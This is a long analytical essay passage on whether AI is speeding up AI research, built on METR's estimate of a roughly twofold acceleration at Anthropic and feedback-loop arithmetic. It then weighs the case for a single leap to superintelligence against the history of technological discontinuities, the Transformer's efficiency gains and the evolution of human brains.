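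Two other facts bear on the assessment's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

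The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. With only public models, one could also argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The newer models make that harder to argue, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well.

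| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Main estimate with its 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump followed by a steeper line | 1.63 after the jump |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

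The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the public scores are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR's choice of "about twice" also relies on the evidence Anthropic removed, and not everyone on the team agreed with the choice.

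METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Slow progress before late 2025 would also make the later slope look unusually steep. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Those skills matter most for AI research, but progress in them may not carry over to other work.

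The tests are also running out of hard questions. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Anthropic had described a similar speedup more cautiously. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which Brinsa quotes, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed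 the company's early warning threshold. The measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference needs to specify how to treat uncertainty.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses, by judgement rather than a formula, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and concluded that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The interviews were inconclusive. One researcher said that people now test many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

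OpenAI's history suggests a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 and still in use after METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster only once, by about the same amount, in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic only began to get the full benefit of the same training method a year later.

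This would explain the size of the change without any feedback from AI. It would also explain why the pace rises less when METR includes every developer, since some of them sped up earlier. The removed evidence might rule this explanation out, but outsiders cannot tell. Future scores could help separate the two explanations, because a new training method should bend the line once and then leave it roughly straight, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep bending it upwards.

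The earlier figures from OpenAI and Google are not comparable to METR's estimate. OpenAI's hundredfold rise was in the company's use of AI for coding, not in how fast its models improve, and AlphaEvolve's 1 percent reduction in training time came from a single project.

### One doubling and sustained acceleration

If Anthropic's progress really did double in speed, whether this starts an intelligence explosion depends on how the speed changes next. In the table, one "generation" is the amount of progress that took a year at the old pace.

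| Speed of progress | 1st generation | 5th generation | 10th generation | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| Twice the old pace, then 10 percent faster, then 5, then 2.5, and so on | 6 months | 5 months | 4.9 months | 4.3 years |
| Twice the old pace, then 20 percent faster every generation | 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.2 months | 2.5 years |

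If every generation multiplies ability by the same factor, the first two rows are both exponential, and doubling the pace only makes the curve steeper. The third row soon settles into a slightly steeper exponential. The pace keeps rising only in the last row, because each generation of models speeds up research more than the one before.

A year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases. Two generations take twelve months at twice the old pace and eleven months with the 20 percent gains, and that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR's main estimate also uses one slope for the whole period since October 2025, so it does not show whether the pace was still rising during that year.

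A loop can permanently double the pace of progress while staying well below the strength it needs to sustain itself. Let k be a reproduction number like Burtsev's, so that each gain in ability leads to a further gain k times as large. Each unit of progress from people and chips then produces a total gain of 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, the total is 2, so the pace doubles. Tripling the pace requires a k of two-thirds, and a tenfold speedup requires 0.9. When k reaches 1, growth becomes self-sustaining and the total has no limit. These figures assume that k stays the same long enough for the further gains to occur, which may not be true at a company whose models change every few months.

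### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers.

1. Better models come from better software and more training compute. If both had contributed equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
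2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, software speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. A two- to threefold speedup therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, AI's help must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

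Tenfold here means that every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's employees reported a similar speedup in informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, saying they worked about twelve times as fast with the best internal model. Applying the first two steps to that figure would make software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. However, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

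Because of the third step, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. If help stayed at tenfold, progress would slow again as the remaining discoveries became harder. Cotra expects help to grow because the models are still improving, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

That condition is demanding. In the table's terms, if the first generation takes six months, five can fit into the next year only if each makes research nearly twice as fast as the one before. The published scores show at most one doubling of the pace, not a doubling with every generation, and some of that increase may have come from hiring or a new training method. Cotra's argument is more convincing on how much AI already helps researchers, although this too depends on METR's central estimate. If AI had raised the overall pace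 by only 30 percent, the same calculation would give a labour gain of about 2.6, near Kwa's estimate for the spring.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop of AI improving AI is too weak for an explosion. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. His main reason is diminishing returns. Keeping up the pace of AI progress has required exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

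Naam and Cotra agree that the growing difficulty of research offsets much of AI's help, but they disagree about how much is left over. Naam puts the loop at a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, a k of 0.1 to 0.2, which would permanently raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 percent. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and the effect lasts, k is about 0.4, and the loop would need to be about two and a half times as strong to reach that threshold. If we use the all-developer figure of 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, k would be 0.24, slightly above Naam's range.

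Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published five weeks later, is the best evidence against that claim, at least for one company. It does less to weaken the conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, which holds at every value of k in the last paragraph. But k could change. If newer models help with more of the work, the loop could later become strong enough to sustain itself, and one year's average would not show this.

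### Bottlenecks and the work that people still do

A shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stay weak. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards METR's result as evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Labour increased much faster than before while compute did not, yet the pace of progress roughly doubled. In the earlier example, where labour and compute are complements, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and software contributes half of it, software progress must be about 2.4 times as fast, which exceeds that limit. With the all-developer figure, software progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast, which is within it.

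Davidson still thinks that compute may hold back progress later, and that some new algorithms may only appear when companies train larger models. The report led Davidson to expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but to think it only moderately more likely that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion. Anthropic's own article describes some bottlenecks that already exist. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. Anthropic has partly automated the review. Such measures can relieve one bottleneck after another, but when Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on past changes,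 it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

Judgement may be the hardest part of research to automate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

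This counts against the idea that AI could already run a laboratory alone, but less against Cotra's tenfold estimate. Epoch AI's tasks differ from training models, and Anthropic's staff can use stronger models than the public can. A model can also save a researcher most of the hours on a task and still produce work that needs correcting. But the corrections limit the speedup. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work, the twentyfold limit from the earlier example would apply, and by Cotra's square-root rule, software progress could be at most about 4.5 times as fast as without AI.

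## One missing insight: the case for a single leap and the record of past inventions

The figures from Anthropic don't settle whether AI's help with research can sustain itself, but a single leap would not require it to. Bostrom suggested that researchers might have every part of a superintelligent system ready except one, so progress would look slow until somebody had the last idea. AI would then go from below the human level to far above it in one step, so falling returns over many rounds of improvement would not matter. But this could happen only if everything except one idea were already in place.

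### A system with one part missing

Suppose a system has ten parts and performs only as well as the worst of them. Nine are a thousand times as good as the tenth. Further work on the nine does not improve the system, but bringing the tenth up to their level makes the system a thousand times as good at once. Anyone who had measured only the system's performance would have seen no sign that such a jump was near.

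The argument is weakest in explaining how the nine parts got so far ahead. Engineers usually work on whatever holds a system back, and have little reason to perfect parts that make no difference yet. The exception is parts that people develop for other purposes. Graphics chips for video games and the text of the internet both existed before anyone used them to train large language models. Bostrom's hardware overhang is one example, and unused data could be another.

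In *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that such resources might still be unused when AI reaches the human level because less capable systems perhaps cannot read at all. The whole library would then become useful at once. The participant added that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the ability to read would appear suddenly. Another commenter pointed out that one could make the missing-insight argument about any project, and that such things rarely seem to happen on a large scale.

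Thorstad's objection that Bostrom gives no evidence for such an insight applies here too. In a comment under *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, Thorstad concedes that one or a few leaps would avoid his objections to sustained growth. But he considers leaps harder to defend, and notes that they abandon recursive self-improvement, the classic basis for the hypothesis. The second point is about the history of the argument and has no bearing on whether a leap will happen. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Evidence about what intelligence is made of, and about how often past inventions have made such leaps, could help.

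### Deep principles or many parts

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the first of these on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a few deep principles, so a team that found a missing one might pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, so no single discovery would add more than a small part of the total.

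In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that a "chunky" insight, a large one about the design of minds, would have to take a system from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined within weeks. He did not count the advantages of silicon chips or self-modifying code, because every competing team has them. That is reasonable if the question is whether one team will outrun the others. But if a shared advantage carried every team's AI to superintelligence at once, that would still be a single leap.

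Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remain undiscovered:

- People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.
- Human reasoning fails in many specific ways.
- Humans have completely dominated their chimpanzee relatives.
- Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.
- The invention of science allowed progress in many different fields.
- AI researchers concentrate on the design of systems and share little content.

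Hanson accepted that human abilities correlate but disputed what follows from this. The correlation might, for example, reflect differences in the general health of people's brains rather than a principle that some brains have and others lack. Science is a better example of one method that helps nearly everywhere, but it took centuries to transform most fields. A deep principle can therefore have enormous effects without causing a sudden leap. The last reason is weak evidence about what is important, because it only shows what AI researchers thought was important.

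Later developments partly support each side. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, lists Lenat's CYC among the easier ones to judge. Yudkowsky thought CYC's approach of building a huge database of facts was an unpromising route to AI, and Hanson disagreed. Language models have since learned everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand. One reader of the review recalled Hanson's view as implying that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. One general method has since produced many skills. But the models had to absorb a vast amount of content first, as Hanson would have expected. Sam Altman has also described GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 as a hundred little things.

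### The search for sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for leaps in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that raises it to 800 now makes 100 years of progress in five, so it comes 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it represents at least a hundred years of progress, and "robust" if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

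AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, then studied 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

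AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology as a whole. The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, including jumps that were not robust, while other trends had 0.7. Some of these features had not been anyone's main goal. For instance, the Paris Gun of the First World War shot shells a record 25 miles into the air, but Germany built it to frighten Parisians.

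The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

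A jump of several centuries can also be fairly small if the earlier trend was slow. The table compares seven of the ten large jumps, mostly using figures from Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

| Event | Measure | Multiple of the earlier record | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 5 | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Weight of ships | 5 | About 400 |
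| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | At least 40 | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 4 | 351 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 2,250 | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 35 | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 3 | 140 |

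Only the atomic bomb beat the earlier record by more than a thousandfold. Some very large multiples, though, amount to relatively few years of progress. In 1957 a rocket launched pellets into space, and after a day they were almost 5,000 times as high as a V-2 had flown in 1944. AI Impacts scores them as just 35 years early because altitude records were already rising fast.

This makes it hard to apply the study to AI. If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a thousandfold leap is only a little over six years of progress. AI Impacts would not count that as a moderate jump, which starts at ten years, yet the leap would be almost unprecedented as a multiple. The multiple is more relevant to Bostrom's scenario, in which one idea must cover a fixed distance, but the speed of the trend shows that AI has recently had room for large gains.

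Several jumps in one measure came from gradual progress in another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was already about as fast as a record-setting ocean liner, but it could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and the first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was four times as fast as the best ship. This resembles Bostrom's scenario, since everything was ready except range. But range improved step by step, with no single missing insight, and anyone who followed aviation could have seen the jump coming.

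### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a leap that follows from one discovery. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress on an exponential trend, and more than three thousand on the other trends considered.

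AI Impacts attributes the leap from conventional to nuclear bombs to the huge gap between the energy in nuclear reactions and in chemical ones, rather than to the minimum amount of uranium or plutonium needed to sustain a chain reaction. Timing also mattered. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their first use. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that by the time people discovered that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building, so there was no long period of small budgets and weak bombs.

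The discovery alone was not enough to build the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and about 90 percent of that went to factories and the production of uranium and plutonium. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues against attributing the suddenness entirely to physics, because scaling up production was part of the technical achievement. A project of this size is very different from one programmer working in a basement, although a software insight might spread without new factories if enough computers already existed.

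The leap also disappears on another measure. The table shows what explosive power equal to a ton of TNT cost, in 2014 dollars.

| Source of explosive power | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average for all atomic bombs by 1946, including development | $111,000 |

The cost figures for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, so they are too low, and AI Impacts considers the evidence weak. Still, atomic bombs were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people look hard for every small improvement in them. Companies now work very hard to improve AI, which is a reason to expect fewer leaps in its overall usefulness than in some narrow ability.

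The comparison with nuclear weapons has another limit. Before anyone had built a bomb, physicists could calculate how much energy a nucleus would release, but no one can make a similar calculation for intelligence. There is therefore no independent reason to believe that a better design would yield a thousandfold gain.

Penicillin is as famous as the atomic bomb, but its effect on syphilis, one of its main uses, was gradual. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found that the sharpest fall in American deaths from the disease came around 1940 and amounted to only five years of progress. Penicillin was not yet widely available, since by June 1942 the United States had made only enough for ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis, begun in 1938, may explain part of that fall. Reported cases dropped by about 80 percent after 1941, but this took fifteen years.

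Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with a combination of arsenic and bismuth. This treatment cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, compared with about 85 percent for penicillin in its first years. But it was toxic and took about a year, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished. Penicillin took about eight days. If the cure rates are comparable, which AI Impacts did not confirm, penicillin raised the share of all patients cured almost fourfold. This large improvement continued a run of rapid progress, since an arsenic drug had brought another in 1910 when it replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have helped the rest.

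### How much AI owes to the Transformer

AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the two AI trends it studied. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was based on just two years of earlier data. Neither trend includes the Transformer, the design Google researchers introduced in 2017 that nearly all large language models now use.

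Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the gains in language models came from. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the requirement by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the Transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 for small models, compared with the LSTM, the leading older design.

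They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extending the trend to larger models gave these estimates for the computing budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of progress, counting every tenfold gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
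| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100 percent |

This seems to strongly support Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few big ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than smooth trends imply. However, their largest models had 29 million adjustable weights, tiny by current standards, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending a curve far beyond the data. They did not test improvements in training data, and their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

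How suddenly the gain arrived depended on a developer's budget. By the same extrapolation, the Transformer already gave about a 77-fold gain at the largest budgets of 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gets 20- to 50-fold from the original translation tests. If the 77-fold estimate is right, about three-quarters of the eventual 352-fold gain (again counting every tenfold gain equally) was available at once to anyone with enough computers, and the rest arrived over six years as budgets grew.

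Whether this counts as a leap depends on the trend used for comparison. At the earlier study's average rate of 2.83-fold a year, a 77-fold gain is about four years of progress. But that average includes the Transformer's contribution. At the rate of the small changes in the table alone, which together gave a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years, a 77-fold gain is about fifty years of progress.

The Transformer is also an example of a hardware overhang. It processes all the words in a passage at once, whereas older designs went through them in order and left much of a parallel chip's capacity unused. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, innovations of this kind made small models worse and became competitive only as the models grew. Someone testing the idea on a home computer could easily have rejected it. Other powerful ideas may therefore remain undiscovered because nobody has tried them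 at a large enough scale, but a lone programmer is unlikely to find them.

Other studies document more of the smaller advances. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A long list is compatible with the finding that one innovation matters most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithms that developers share. It compares large language models, nearly all of which already use the Transformer, so it would miss the gain from adopting that architecture.

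The biggest insight in recent AI was thus equivalent to having between twenty and a few hundred times as much computing power. It did not take AI past human level, and developers spent years adding computing power, data and smaller improvements to get its full benefit.

### Three routes to a thousandfold gain

A thousandfold gain could come from ten doublings, three tenfold leaps or one thousandfold leap. The table shows how much each route depends on every step working.

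| Route | Total if every step works fully | Total if each percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the last | Chance each step needs for an even chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings | 1,024-fold | 141-fold | 93 percent |
| Three tenfold leaps | 1,000-fold | 754-fold | 79 percent |
| One thousandfold leap | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 50 percent |

Diminishing returns reduce the chance of success most for the ten doublings and don't affect the single leap. The last column assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which understates the chance that all ten doublings succeed. Each doubling resembles the one before, so a success is evidence that the next will work too. Long trends in chips and software also support the doublings. The open question for the sustained model is whether returns stay high enough for ten doublings in a row.

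Three tenfold leaps would need rare breakthroughs to come close together. Of the 12 trends in which AI Impacts found a large, robust jump, only two had more than one. AI has arguably had two steps of about this size in training efficiency: the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to ten times as much training compute. If such steps came at random, once every seven years on average, the chance of at least three in a given three-year period would be about 1 percent. If automated research made them seven times as frequent, it would be nearly 60 percent. That higher figure brings back the feedback loop, however, and assumes that more research produces proportionately more breakthroughs. (A tenfold gain in efficiency is also not the same as a tenfold gain in intelligence.)

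A single thousandfold leap would need an advance on the scale of the atomic bomb, far larger than what the Transformer offered when it appeared. A record of steady progress also gives no reason to expect such a sudden jump. AI Impacts reviewed arguments that human-level AI would be more prone to such jumps than other technologies, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

A smaller leap is easier to defend, and it might also speed up later progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, progress rose from 0.4 degrees a year to 5.7 with the superconductor of 1987. If AI followed this pattern, about seven of the ten doublings would remain after a tenfold leap, but each might take less time than before.

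## Human evolution as a precedent for a leap in intelligence

Human evolution may be a precedent for a leap as large as the one in Bostrom's scenario, which has few parallels in the history of technology. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago. A human brain is now three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans do algebra and build spacecraft. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes this history as evidence that improving a mind can bring very large returns. If that holds for machines, an AI only a little better than its predecessors might be able to do things that none of them could.

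### Did each improvement get harder?

Yudkowsky mainly argues that human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. The argument assumes that the two steps were about equally large, which nobody can measure. Yudkowsky concedes this and relies on a general impression that brains, tools and the anatomy of speech improved at a steady or slightly rising pace.

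He then asks what would happen if a mind improved itself. Natural selection acted on human ancestors from outside, and their intelligence did not speed it up. In an AI that improves itself, each gain would speed up the next.

The result of self-improvement depends heavily on how intelligence increases with the effort put into it. Suppose a mind puts effort into improving itself at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if it is proportional to the total effort so far, becomes infinite in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of that effort, and grows only linearly if it is proportional to the square root.

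Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing linear or "moderately superlinear" returns, which could mean either exponential or singular growth. But he thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, as our ancestors competed more with their brains and less with their bodies. Stronger selection could explain all of the apparent acceleration, in which case returns would be only linear. Human evolution would then be a precedent for exponential growth at an unknown rate, which need not amount to an intelligence explosion.

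He has a better argument for high returns, based on energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a mutation makes a brain more efficient, the animal can do the same thinking with a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. If extra thinking had been of little use, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

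The returns in this argument, however, are measured in surviving children rather than problems solved. Being slightly cleverer than a rival for the same mate could bring a large reward. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would make the returns look higher than they would be for an AI working on a scientific problem.

### An ordinary primate brain, enlarged

The earliest members of the human lineage had brains of about 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. By the late Old Stone Age the average had reached 1,499 millilitres. Brain size doubled roughly every 3.3 million years on average, but the growth was uneven. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another standstill until 700,000, and then growth until about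 10,000 years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* associates the arrival of *Homo erectus* with an 80 percent jump in brain size.

Even so, Gingerich found that the typical change from one generation to the next was about the same as biologists observe in living species today. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, concluded that most of the growth took place within species and that growth was faster in more recent lineages. These findings support Yudkowsky's impression of a rising pace, at least for brain size, and make a single lucky mutation an unlikely explanation.

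The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in the brains of many species by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei in the liquid. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves are bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as large. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) used these rules to predict how many neurons a primate or rodent brain of human size would have. The table adds the African elephant, from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

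| Brain | Weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (a rodent) | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Predicted rodent of human brain size | 1,500 g | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Predicted primate of human brain size | 1,500 g | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
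| African elephant | About three times the human brain | 257 billion | At most 6 billion |

By this count, humans have slightly fewer neurons than a typical primate with a brain that size would. The match may be less close than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. The total is also a poor guide to intelligence. Elephants have more neurons than humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide, because humans have more there than elephants do.

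Herculano-Houzel's rules imply that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and that gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Yet gorillas have no advantage over baboons comparable to science. A threefold increase therefore does not always bring a leap, and if it brought one in humans, something else must have made that increase special. Herculano-Houzel suggests that additional neurons might add more ability in brains that are already large, or that abilities might appear once a brain passes some threshold. Neither suggestion explains where the threshold would be or whether there is another above the human level.

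Yudkowsky doubts that brain size was the main cause. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, the change should have taken much less time. He attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information. Counting neurons cannot show whether he is right, because two brains with the same number could have very different connections. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* favours a simpler change. It attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into early infancy, following changes in how a few genes are regulated.

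The evolution of human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the view that every step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. His argument holds for the range between chimpanzees and people, provided that better algorithms came with the extra neurons. The record of chess programs suggests that hardware alone might have achieved much less.

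### Large brains before rapid progress

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*. For roughly 95 percent of the time since then, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and the population grew extremely slowly. Farming, writing and science came later, while the average brain became slightly smaller. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today but could not have built a radio.

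Modern technology depends on more than individual intelligence. On one account, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich helped popularize, humans succeed mainly because they learn from one another, so useful knowledge builds up over generations. A chimpanzee has to rediscover most of what it knows. Better individual brains may have mattered mostly because they made this learning possible.

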